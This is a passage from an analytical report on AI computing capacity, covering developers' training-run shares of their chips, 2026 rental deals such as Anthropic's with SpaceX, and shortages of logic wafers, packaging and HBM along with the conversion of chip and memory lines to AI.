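| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is slightly too low because the research total still includes experiments for those models. A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked. MiniMax's share fits this explanation and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to test it. Final runs account for a minority of research spending at all three companies, even though their budgets differ 35-fold.

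These splits allow an estimate of how much of the world's stock OpenAI's final training runs use. The table combines the company's size and research share in 2025 with the only available figure for its final runs, which is from 2024.

| Step | H100e | Share of operational stock |
|---|---|---|
| All operational AI chips, end of 2025 | 16 million | 100% |
| OpenAI's chips | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Half for research and training | 870,000 | 5.4% |
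| 9.6% of that for final runs, averaged over a year | 84,000 | 0.5% |

A developer with a tenth of the world's chips may therefore devote only about one in 200 of the world's chips to its final runs over a year. The last row covers all the models it releases, not just the largest. The result is close to the year share of about 0.4% estimated for GPT-6 Astra from the size of its cluster. An average of 84,000 H100e over a year is the same amount of computing as 255,000 for 120 days, almost exactly the amount given by the middle assumptions for Astra. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI had more chips by 2026 and all of these figures are rough.

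The 9.6% is a share of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because they fail, wait for engineers or run at sizes poorly suited to the hardware. If experiments had half the utilization of final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the research FLOP.

OpenAI could also do a much larger training run without more chips. The half of its computing power used for research at the end of 2025 was 3.4 times the size of the cluster assumed for Astra. But those chips were spread over many sites, and using all of them for one model would have stopped the experiments that improve later models.

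### Capacity deals in 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. The site has more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. Together with part of Colossus 2, it cost Anthropic $1.25 billion a month. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), further agreements raised the value of the SpaceX deals to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

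Renting computing power at short notice costs more than renting it on a long contract. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly three times the $1.30 to $1.60 that long contracts cost in August 2025.

This makes spending a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic has gained. Its computing costs rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, of which $5.0 billion went to short-term capacity. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending was growing faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year. The $4.9 billion of longer-term spending would pay for about 1.75 million H100e at the first quarter's average cost, and the short-term spending would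 pay for another 0.5 million at Google's price. That total of about 2.3 million would be nearly twice what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but the world's operational stock had grown almost as fast, to about 30 million. Anthropic's share would still be 7 to 8%, or about 9% if it paid half of Google's price for the short-term capacity.

In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, or more than 5 million H100e. OpenAI could reach that level. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing this year. At OpenAI's average cost per H100e in 2025, this would pay for a fleet that grows to about 4 million H100e by December, or about 6 million if the cost fell by a fifth. OpenAI would then have 10 to 14% of an operational stock of about 42 million H100e.

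The forecast for Anthropic looks too high, because its fleet would have to more than double in a few months. Its scheduled longer-term payments for the fourth quarter are $5.2 billion, hardly more than in the third, though this excludes some leases that have not started. About 3 million H100e seems more likely, even with the full SpaceX capacity.

SpaceXAI may have fewer chips for its own models than it had a year ago. The two Colossus sites had about 1.75 million H100e in late November. If Anthropic pays the same price per H100e as Google, its $3.1 billion a month would rent more than 900,000 of them. Google rents another 280,000. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, that would leave roughly half a million, minus a smaller number rented to the developer Reflection AI.

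Anthropic's commitments for later years are far larger than its present use. They total about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Google's cloud accounts for about $121.3 billion of that, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also plans to lease chips in data centres dedicated to its own use, which would replace some of the expensive short-term capacity. Some contracts run for up to 20 years, and Cape Fear Advisors noted that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money.

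## How much chip-making capacity AI already takes

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for the next few years depend largely on chips that factories have not made yet. Each chip needs a processor cut from an advanced logic wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging such as CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the other logic wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

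A more detailed account by Epoch AI gives slightly lower shares:

| Component | Used by the four designers in 2025 | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 0.39 million wafers | 3.8 million wafers | 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 0.56 million wafers | 0.64 million wafers | 87% |
| HBM | $31.5 billion | $35 billion | 90% |

The designers use about 0.4 million logic wafers in both accounts, so the gap between 12% and 10% comes from their different supply figures. The first account assumes that TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so it compares the chips of 2025 with the roughly 3.4 million wafers made from September 2024 to August 2025. The second counts a wafer when TSMC finishes it, about 10 weeks before the chip ships, and therefore covers a later period, when TSMC's output was higher. Both accounts allow about eight weeks for packaging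 and memory.

### How the account works

Epoch AI starts from its estimates of chips sold and adds chips that used up components without appearing in sales. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Earlier that year it had written off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that US export rules prevented it from selling. It also held unfinished chips and spare memory. Epoch AI divides the dollar value of this inventory by the estimated cost of making each chip to get a number of chips. Suppliers hold Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips, so for those two companies Epoch AI extrapolates from the growth in production.

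Epoch AI next converts chips into components by estimating how many processor pieces fit on a wafer, what fraction of them work (typically 50 to 85%, and lower for larger pieces), and how many packages survive assembly. A failed package wastes the processor and memory inside it.

The estimate of logic wafer supply is based on TSMC's revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $10.81 billion from 5-nanometre wafers. At $17,500 each, that is about 618,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's assumed 90% share of the market gives a world total of 686,000. For HBM, Epoch AI estimates the whole market by dividing a memory maker's HBM revenue by its market share, then checks the result against Micron's public estimates. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so that estimate relies on analysts' reports.

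Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so each of the 10,000 simulations described in Epoch AI's *FAQ* draws the uncertain ones at random from their likely ranges. The annual results fit outside estimates fairly well. JP Morgan put AMD's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 52,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. The research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. The largest disagreement is over Google, for which JP Morgan estimated 96,000 CoWoS wafers and Epoch AI 81,000. JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

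### One chip from sale to factory

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists about 541,000 Nvidia B300s sold in the third quarter of 2025. Each B300 has 288 GB of HBM and two processor pieces of about 800 mm² each. About 60 of these pieces fit on a 300 mm wafer. If two thirds of them work, the wafer yields 40 pieces, enough for 20 GPUs. If 5% of packages then fail, 19 GPUs remain.

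In a CoWoS package, the processor and memory sit on a thin layer of silicon, which TSMC makes on separate wafers. For a B300, this layer is a square roughly 54 mm on each side, so about 16 fit on a wafer and about 15 remain usable after packaging. The table is also based on an assumed HBM price of $15 per gigabyte.

| Component | Calculation | Amount needed | Share of world supply at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
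| Logic | 541,000 ÷ 19 | 28,500 wafers | 3% |
| Packaging | 541,000 ÷ 15.2 | 35,600 wafers | 23% |
| HBM | 541,000 × 288 GB ÷ 0.95 | 164 million GB ($2.5 billion) | 29% |

Most of this production took place before the quarter in which Nvidia sold the chips. The last column follows Epoch AI's method, with 77% of the logic wafers counted in the second quarter and the rest in the third. For packaging and memory, two thirds is counted in the second quarter and the rest in the third.

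The example also shows why AI companies can outbid other buyers for logic. At $17,500 per wafer, the processor silicon in a B300 costs about $920, and the finished GPU sells for roughly $43,000. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices, the added cost would be only about 2% of the GPU's selling price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025 for a similar reason. TSMC's lines were already busy, but AI designers could expand by outbidding other customers instead of waiting for new factories.

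### The eightfold calculation

If AI chips used 12% of advanced logic wafers, it is tempting to conclude that AI output could grow about eightfold (1 ÷ 0.12 = 8.3) by taking all of them. But every chip needs all three components, so the component with the least to spare sets the limit:

largest possible growth = 1 ÷ largest component share

The four designers used 90% of the HBM supply in 2025, so buying all the rest would have let them make at most about 11% more chips of the same kinds. Some of that remaining memory was already going into other companies' AI chips, so the world's total output of AI chips would have grown by less.

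Taking wafers from phone makers would not have relieved the packaging shortage either. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's phone processors use a different packaging method, which stacks the memory on top of the processor, and that TSMC does this work on separate lines.

The memory limit is somewhat flexible, because designers can choose how much memory to put in a chip. B200s are as fast as B300s but have two-thirds as much memory (192 GB each), so the same supply of HBM could provide 1.5 times as much computing power if it went into B200s. That would also take 1.5 times as much packaging, which was not available.

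Packaging and memory capacity can expand, which would let AI chips use more of the unused logic capacity. Making 8.3 times as many chips of the same kinds as in 2025 would take about 390,000 packaging wafers a month. TSMC's capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025, and it plans to reach 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). With all of that planned capacity, AI designers could make 5.6 times as many of their 2025 chips, using 2.2 million logic wafers a year, or 57% of the 2025 supply. Memory makers would have to expand HBM output by a similar factor.

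The number of chips would grow less, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC already makes packages five times the size of the largest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing packages 14 times the size of that pattern (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). Fewer of these larger packages fit on a wafer, though each holds more computing power.

The eightfold figure also leaves out the other advanced chips that AI data centres need, such as ordinary processors and network switches. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that about 109,000 3-nanometre wafers would be enough for roughly 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. That works out to six or seven GPUs per wafer, compared with 19 B300s per wafer in the example above. The estimate may include the other chips in a Rubin system, which also use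 3-nanometre wafers.

### What counts as an advanced wafer

Names such as "3 nanometre" identify generations of manufacturing technology and no longer correspond to a measurement on the chip. Epoch AI's boundary includes two of TSMC's process families, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre. The 5-nanometre family includes the "4-nanometre" processes that Nvidia used for Hopper and Blackwell and the one Amazon used for Trainium2. Google's TPU7x and AMD's MI350 use processes from the 3-nanometre family.

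The estimate excludes the 2-nanometre process, which TSMC began using for mass production in late 2025, as well as 7-nanometre and older lines. For the designers it covers, it counts only AI chips, so the ordinary processors and network chips in an AI data centre fall under "other" uses. It also omits chips from Meta, Microsoft and smaller designers. The logic share therefore understates how much AI takes in total.

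Leaving out older production lines makes little difference to the amount of computing power AI could gain. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, has one processor piece about as large as each of the two in a Blackwell GPU. It provides 0.32 H100e, while each Blackwell piece provides 1.27, so a wafer of A100s holds about a quarter as much computing power as a wafer of Blackwell pieces. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 10% of its wafer revenue from 7-nanometre wafers and 61% from the 3- and 5-nanometre families. Even if a 7-nanometre wafer costs only half as much as a newer one, TSMC's entire 7-nanometre output would add only about 8% to the computing power that the newer lines could produce.

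Some of Blackwell's advantage comes from better design, so a modern design would get more computing power from a 7-nanometre wafer than the A100 does. But older chips also use more of the scarcest components for the same computing power. 80 GB A100s need 250 GB of HBM per H100e, more than twice as much as B300s. They also need more electricity for the same computation, since the B200 does about three times as much per watt, according to Epoch AI.

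### How the shortage moved in 2025

The four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell during 2025, which the annual figures don't show. They used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers used between 83 and 86% of it for the rest of the year.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer over the same period. The four designers took 64 to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, but 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. Nvidia's newer chips had much more memory, and its spending on HBM rose from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025. Chinese companies had also been large buyers until US export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone.

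The 97% figure overstates how much memory went into chips. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, Nvidia bought about $1 billion of HBM in the fourth quarter that it had not used by the end of its financial year in January. Excluding that memory, the four designers' share would have been about 88%. The stockpiling suggests that Nvidia expected memory to stay scarce, but the quarterly figures are too uncertain to show exactly when memory became a tighter limit than packaging.

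### The move to 3 nanometres

Logic chips became much scarcer for AI chip designers in 2026 because several of them moved to the same manufacturing process at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's recent TPUs all use TSMC's 3-nanometre family. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centres.

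The 60% covers only 3-nanometre wafers, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which also covers the 5-nanometre family. TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). At 165,000 a month for the whole year, AI's 60% would be about 1.2 million wafers, three times what the four designers used from both families in 2025. If the 5-nanometre family's output stays at its late-2025 level, those wafers would be roughly a quarter of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre output.

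The true share is higher, because Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, and Blackwells use 5-nanometre wafers. Some of the increase comes from the broader definition of AI chips. Still, the logic capacity not yet used for AI would now allow less than fourfold growth, even with unlimited packaging and memory, so the eightfold figure is out of date.

### Which component binds in late 2026

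A component is a binding constraint if one more unit of it would let factories make more AI chips. A component can be sold out without being a binding constraint. For example, if TSMC builds just enough packaging capacity for its processors, both can be fully booked, but adding packaging capacity alone would not produce more chips.

For this reason, Chiam and colleagues saw 3-nanometre wafers as the main limit and packaging as "tight but easing". They expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other factories. TSMC lacked the cleanroom space to install more machines. Packaging has more alternatives. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some H200s, and Google and Amazon have begun to use a competing method from Intel.

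Epoch AI emphasized memory more. In May 2026, it described all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. HBM production is hard to expand because a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and in 2026 ordinary memory became roughly as profitable. Chiam and colleagues agreed that memory would be the next obstacle if designers obtained more logic wafers, so they and Epoch AI mostly disagree about which shortage comes first.

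Others are less convinced that packaging has eased. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that all three were still in short supply. AsiaAI.FYI expects packaging to remain a significant bottleneck until at least 2028, though it also puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, above Epoch AI's range of 90,000 to 110,000. If the higher figure is right, capacity has nearly doubled in a year, which makes packaging less likely to be the main limit.

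3-nanometre wafers and HBM probably both limit AI chip production now, with packaging close behind. The limit also depends on the chip. For example, a shortage of HBM directly restricts Blackwell production, but a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers does not. This judgement is less certain than the one for 2025 because, as of late November 2026, the quarterly data in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* ran only to the end of 2025.

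The shortage of logic wafers has continued into the autumn. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that cloud companies saw "silicon from TSMC" as their bottleneck, ahead of electrical power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. In October he said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, that customers were raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded, and that he could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

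## How other chip lines have been converted to AI

TSMC's next 3-nanometre factory will not start mass production until the first half of 2027, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Until then, extra AI chips have to come mainly from existing production lines. Sometimes a manufacturer only has to print a different chip on the same machines. In other cases, it empties an old factory and keeps little more than the building.

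The table ranks the main kinds of conversion from easiest to hardest. The times are rough estimates because manufacturers rarely publish how long a conversion takes.

| Conversion | Time until extra AI chips appear | Main cost | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wafers instead of phone wafers on the same process | About half a year | Almost no new equipment | One phone wafer for each AI wafer |
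| 5-nanometre line refitted for 3 nanometres | Half a year to a year for each batch of machines | Some new machines, plus a temporary fall in profit | 5-nanometre wafers, during the refit and afterwards |
| Ordinary memory line switched to HBM | Several months to more than a year | Stacking and testing equipment | 3 to 4 GB of ordinary memory for each GB of HBM |
| Old factory turned into a packaging plant | One to two years | Nearly all the equipment | Everything the old factory made |
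| Mature-process line used for AI processors | Two to three years, mostly for design | A new chip design, then far more electricity | About eight wafers for the computing power of one advanced wafer |

### Which tools and steps carry over

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, project a pattern onto it from a mask (a plate that carries the design) and etch away the unwanted parts. The manufacturing process fixes the materials, the order of the steps and the machine settings, while the masks determine whether the result is a phone processor or a GPU.

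Switching from one chip to another made with the same process therefore takes little more than a different set of masks, which Nvidia and Google already have for their current chips. TSMC needs about three months to process an advanced wafer, and Epoch AI assumes another ten weeks before the finished chip ships. If TSMC started AI wafers instead of phone wafers, it would produce more AI chips about half a year later.

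A newer process needs more steps and tighter tolerances, so TSMC has to replace or adjust some machines. A memory line converted to HBM keeps most of its equipment but needs a second set of machines to stack the chips. Packaging uses much coarser patterns than processors do, so an old factory converted to packaging can reuse its cleanroom, power supply and water treatment, but few of its machines.

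### Phone wafers on the 3-nanometre lines

The clearest case of AI chips displacing other products is TSMC's 3-nanometre family. TSMC first sold these wafers in 2023, and phones and PCs drove most of the demand for them until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of the wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 wafers in 2026, and that a quarter of those could instead make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU7x.

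Nvidia rates a Rubin at about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for training, or 8.8 H100e. The last column compares each option with the 33 million H100e that would be added in 2026 if additions grow 2.5-fold from 2025.

| Chip made from a quarter of the phone wafers | Number | H100e | Compared with a year's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 0.7 million | 6.2 million | 19% |
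| Google TPU7x | 1.5 million | 3.5 million | 10% |

At six or seven GPUs per wafer, moving all of TSMC's phone wafers to Rubins would raise additions to AI computing power by only about 75%. This low rate may allow for the other chips in a Rubin system. At the B300's rate of 19 GPUs per wafer, the same quarter of the phone wafers would make 2 million GPUs, or 18 million H100e.

The 0.7 million Rubins would also need memory and packaging. At 288 GB each, and allowing for some losses in packaging, they would take about 5% of the HBM that Chiam and colleagues expected customers to want in 2026. If their packages are about as large as a B300's, they would take nearly 5% of the year's CoWoS capacity. These shares are small, but suppliers had already sold nearly all of both.

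The forecast for 2027 implies a much larger shift. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise 3-nanometre output from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. If output averages 165,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027, and AI's share rises from 60% to 86%, AI's use would grow from 1.2 million wafers in 2026 to 2.1 million in 2027. Roughly half of the increase would come from higher output, and the rest from wafers that phone and PC chips had used the year before.

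Phone makers would not lose all of those chips, because many of them are moving to the 2-nanometre process anyway. Phone companies have usually been the first large customers for a new process, and AI chips have followed a generation or so later. This means that in much of the "conversion", AI designers are taking over lines that phone makers were about to leave. The shortage may speed up the move, since a phone maker that cannot get enough 3-nanometre wafers has to keep selling an older chip or switch to 2 nanometres early.

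The 86% may also be too high. Two months earlier, Kundojjala and colleagues at the same research firm had forecast that Nvidia would overtake Apple in 3-nanometre wafers by the last quarter of 2027. If all non-AI customers together got only 14% of the output that year, Nvidia should pass Apple well before then.

AI has so far accounted for most of TSMC's revenue growth, but the company's phone revenue has also risen. In the first quarter of 2024, phones brought in 38% of TSMC's $18.9 billion in revenue, or about $7.2 billion, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). By the second quarter of 2026, the phone share had fallen to 22%, but total revenue had grown to $40.2 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so phones brought in about $8.8 billion. Over the same period, revenue from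 high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, tripled from $8.7 billion to $26.5 billion. Phone makers may nevertheless be getting fewer wafers, because each wafer now costs more.

Whether TSMC deliberately favours AI customers is disputed. Chiam and colleagues wrote that AI companies were getting clear priority over consumer electronics. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company does not "play favorites". Both could be true if AI companies got priority because they ordered more and committed earlier.

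### Refitting 5-nanometre lines

TSMC has been refitting 5-nanometre lines for 3 nanometres since 2024. Both processes use the same basic type of transistor, the FinFET, and the same extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so much of the equipment carries over. Equipment makes up about 80% of the initial cost of a factory, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm fab costs*, so reusing it avoids a large expense. Moving to 2 nanometres is a bigger step because that process uses a new type of transistor.

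In January 2024, TSMC said the conversion would use capital more efficiently in the long run but would take "cost and effort" at first (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). It expected to do most of the work in the second half of that year and to lose 1 to 2 percentage points of gross margin. TSMC's revenue in that half-year was about $50 billion, so the expected loss was equivalent to $0.5 billion to $1 billion of gross profit. Any new machines would have been a capital expense on top of that.

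A wafer made with N3E, the main version of the 3-nanometre process, provides at most about 1.5 times as much computing power as a 5-nanometre wafer. N3E fits about 1.3 times as many transistors into the same area and runs 18% faster, according to a table in AnandTech's *TSMC*. But each wafer spends longer on the machines, so a refitted line makes fewer of them. If its output fell by a third, the line would produce no more computing power than before.

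Because 5-nanometre lines already make Blackwell chips, refitting one adds a lot of AI computing power only if it used to make something else. The main purpose of refitting is to produce the 3-nanometre wafers that the newest AI chips need.

TSMC has not said how much capacity it has converted, but the total is probably substantial. It plans to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026, before any of its announced new 3-nanometre factories opens, so the increase must come from refitted lines, machines added to existing buildings and higher output from existing machines. That is at least 600,000 wafers a year, more than five times as many as the quarter of phone wafers that Chiam and colleagues considered.

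TSMC also shares work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, so machines on an older line can process some layers of a newer chip. TSMC was still converting 5-nanometre machines in July 2026, and Evertiq reported in October that the conversion was continuing.

Changing a factory's plans before it opens costs much less, because no production stops. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* reports that TSMC planned its second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, for 6- and 7-nanometre chips, then considered 4 nanometres before choosing 3. The factory will open in 2028.

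### From ordinary memory to HBM

HBM and the ordinary memory (DRAM) in phones and PCs start on similar production lines. To make HBM, the manufacturer also etches vertical channels through each memory chip, fills them with metal, grinds the chip thin and stacks 8 or 12 chips on top of a base chip. The channels and extra connections take up space, so fewer gigabytes fit on a wafer, and one faulty chip can ruin a whole stack. HBM therefore needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expected this ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation introduced in 2026.

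Memory makers quickly shifted towards HBM while it was more profitable. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide HBM sales rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At SK Hynix, HBM grew from about 30% to 40% of memory revenue in a single quarter in late 2024. Micron's quarterly HBM sales went from just over $1 billion to nearly $2 billion during 2025.

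In 2026, HBM took most of the industry's additional wafer capacity. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of that year's memory demand in gigabytes. At three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte of other memory, it would occupy about 22% of the wafers.

The shift contributed to a severe shortage of ordinary memory, and prices soared. Demand also rose because cloud companies were replacing old servers and AI servers themselves need a lot of ordinary memory. Nvidia's Rubin systems have 1,536 GB of it for each CPU, three times as much as the previous generation. Two GPUs share each CPU, so each GPU comes with 768 GB of ordinary memory and 288 GB of HBM. Because HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, the two use nearly the same amount of capacity. Converting too many memory lines to HBM would therefore leave AI servers short of ordinary memory.

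Higher memory prices make phones more expensive. Phone companies had placed orders expecting sales to grow slightly in 2026, but by March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall of more than 10%. In July, TSMC said rising component prices were hurting consumer products, especially cheap ones. The memory shortage can therefore free logic wafers for AI. If phone makers cut their 3-nanometre orders by 10 to 15%, the freed wafers would be enough for about 300,000 to 400,000 Rubins, using Chiam and colleagues' conversion rate. The actual cut may be smaller, because phones with 3-nanometre chips are mostly expensive models whose buyers can more easily afford a price rise.

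Weak consumer sales also free memory production capacity that can be converted to HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would release ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in gigabytes. But after conversion, the same wafers would meet only about 27% of that demand, or 20% with HBM4, which yields fewer gigabytes per wafer. A 10% fall, the mild end of the range they considered most likely, would meet 8 to 11%. Memory makers had probably already planned for a fall of that size.

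Making HBM that customers will accept is also difficult. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to transfer about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, but in early 2026 manufacturers struggled to reach that speed with good yields. Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung. A memory maker that switches its wafers to HBM may therefore have few stacks to sell for some time.

### Old factories and mature processes

When an old factory is converted to chip packaging, the building is often the most useful part. In August 2024, TSMC agreed to buy a display-panel factory in Tainan from the Taiwanese company Innolux for about NT$17 billion ($530 million), and it has since been converting the site into a packaging plant. The existing building and cleanrooms save construction time, but the display-panel machines can't be used for CoWoS.

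TSMC is also closing two of its oldest factories, which process 150 mm and 200 mm wafers. It said in April 2026 that it would use the space to support "leading-edge applications", but did not say whether these include packaging. CoWoS uses 300 mm wafers, which the old machines could not process. TSMC said its other factories could fully supply the existing customers, so little output would be lost.

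This is a change from TSMC's earlier practice. Some years ago, a blog post by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reported that TSMC had never closed a factory and had instead moved ageing lines to specialized products that suited their equipment, such as sensors and power chips.

Mature lines could in theory make AI processors, but the processors would perform poorly. Nvidia's V100 of 2017, made on a 12-nanometre process, had a processor almost exactly as large as the H100's but only about an eighth of its 16-bit speed. Matching one H100 therefore takes about eight V100s and eight times as much wafer area. Eight V100s also draw over three times as much power as one H100 and, like 7-nanometre chips, need more of the scarce HBM and packaging.

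Mature lines help AI mainly by making supporting parts, such as chips that regulate power. In July 2026, TSMC named power management as one of the few areas of mature production with strong demand. Much of the other mature production has spare capacity, but that capacity cannot relieve the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers.

### What slows conversion

Large customers plan far ahead. TSMC has known Apple's orders about three years in advance, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and has built factories based on those orders. Taking wafers away from Apple at short notice would damage a relationship worth $24 billion a year to TSMC, and Apple could give more work to Intel or Samsung.

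Chip design is the main obstacle when the available capacity is on a different process or at another company. A Rubin chip cannot be made on a free 5-nanometre line, let alone one of Intel's, without a thorough redesign. Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that moving Apple's chips away from TSMC would cost $2 billion to $5 billion and lead to two to three years of inferior products. Wei said in July that adopting a new manufacturing technology and bringing a chip to full production takes about five years. Moving wafers between existing products at TSMC is the fastest option because it avoids this delay.

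Manufacturers also fear being left with idle equipment if AI demand collapses. Wei called himself "very nervous" about TSMC's spending in January 2026, and Stratechery blames the shortage on the company's caution after 2021. Customers' forecasts are hard to use because several customers may be counting on winning the same business. Wei said in July, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC therefore checks whether its customers' customers have buildings and racks ready for the chips.

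The easiest conversions are also easy to reverse, so companies making them worry less about a slump. A 3-nanometre line that makes Rubins can go back to making phone chips, and a memory maker can switch wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory, though its stacking machines would then stand idle. A CoWoS plant has few customers outside AI, so packaging is the riskier investment, even though a packaging line costs much less than a logic factory.

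Packaging was still a limit in July 2026, when Wei said TSMC's capacity was so tight that it was holding back his customers' growth. Four months earlier, Chiam and colleagues had been more optimistic, describing the limit as "easing". Wei welcomed Intel's competing packaging method because TSMC still sells the wafers for the chips that Intel packages.

### Whether price alone can move capacity

The argument for relying on price is that wafer prices matter little to AI designers. Processor silicon makes up only about 2% of a B300's selling price, so Nvidia could pay several times the present wafer price and still make a profit. Phone makers could absorb much less of an increase. At $20,000 per wafer, a 100 mm² phone processor costs about $40, so a fivefold increase in the wafer price, to $100,000, would add about $160 to each phone's cost. If TSMC auctioned its wafers, AI designers would probably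 win most of them within a year.

TSMC, however, mostly allocates scarce wafers by negotiation, not auction. TechNode reported in June 2026 that 3-nanometre prices might rise 15% in the second half of the year, far too little to drive phone makers away. Wei said he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because customers could not survive it and TSMC depends on their trust. Stratechery argues that TSMC will take more risk only if it fears losing business to a competitor, whatever its customers say.

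Memory is a better test because its prices have moved much more freely. As the argument predicts, manufacturers converted lines to HBM while it was more profitable. The resulting shortage then raised the price of ordinary memory until it was about as profitable as HBM, which removed the reason to convert more. At $15 per gigabyte, HBM brings in the same revenue per wafer as ordinary memory at $5, before counting the cost of stacking. HBM4 needs nearly four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so its break-even price is below $4. AI companies can restart the shift by paying more, but HBM contracts fix prices in advance, and Chiam and colleagues expected the next round of negotiations to take effect in 2027.

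Higher prices can therefore shift existing capacity to AI, particularly in memory, but this takes a year or more. They cannot quickly add cleanrooms or packaging lines. Higher bids also raise costs for AI companies, which need ordinary memory and processors from the same factories. Wei said that TSMC was already working with customers to balance wafers between AI chips and the ordinary processors that AI agents need.

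### Gaming and phone chips that already exist

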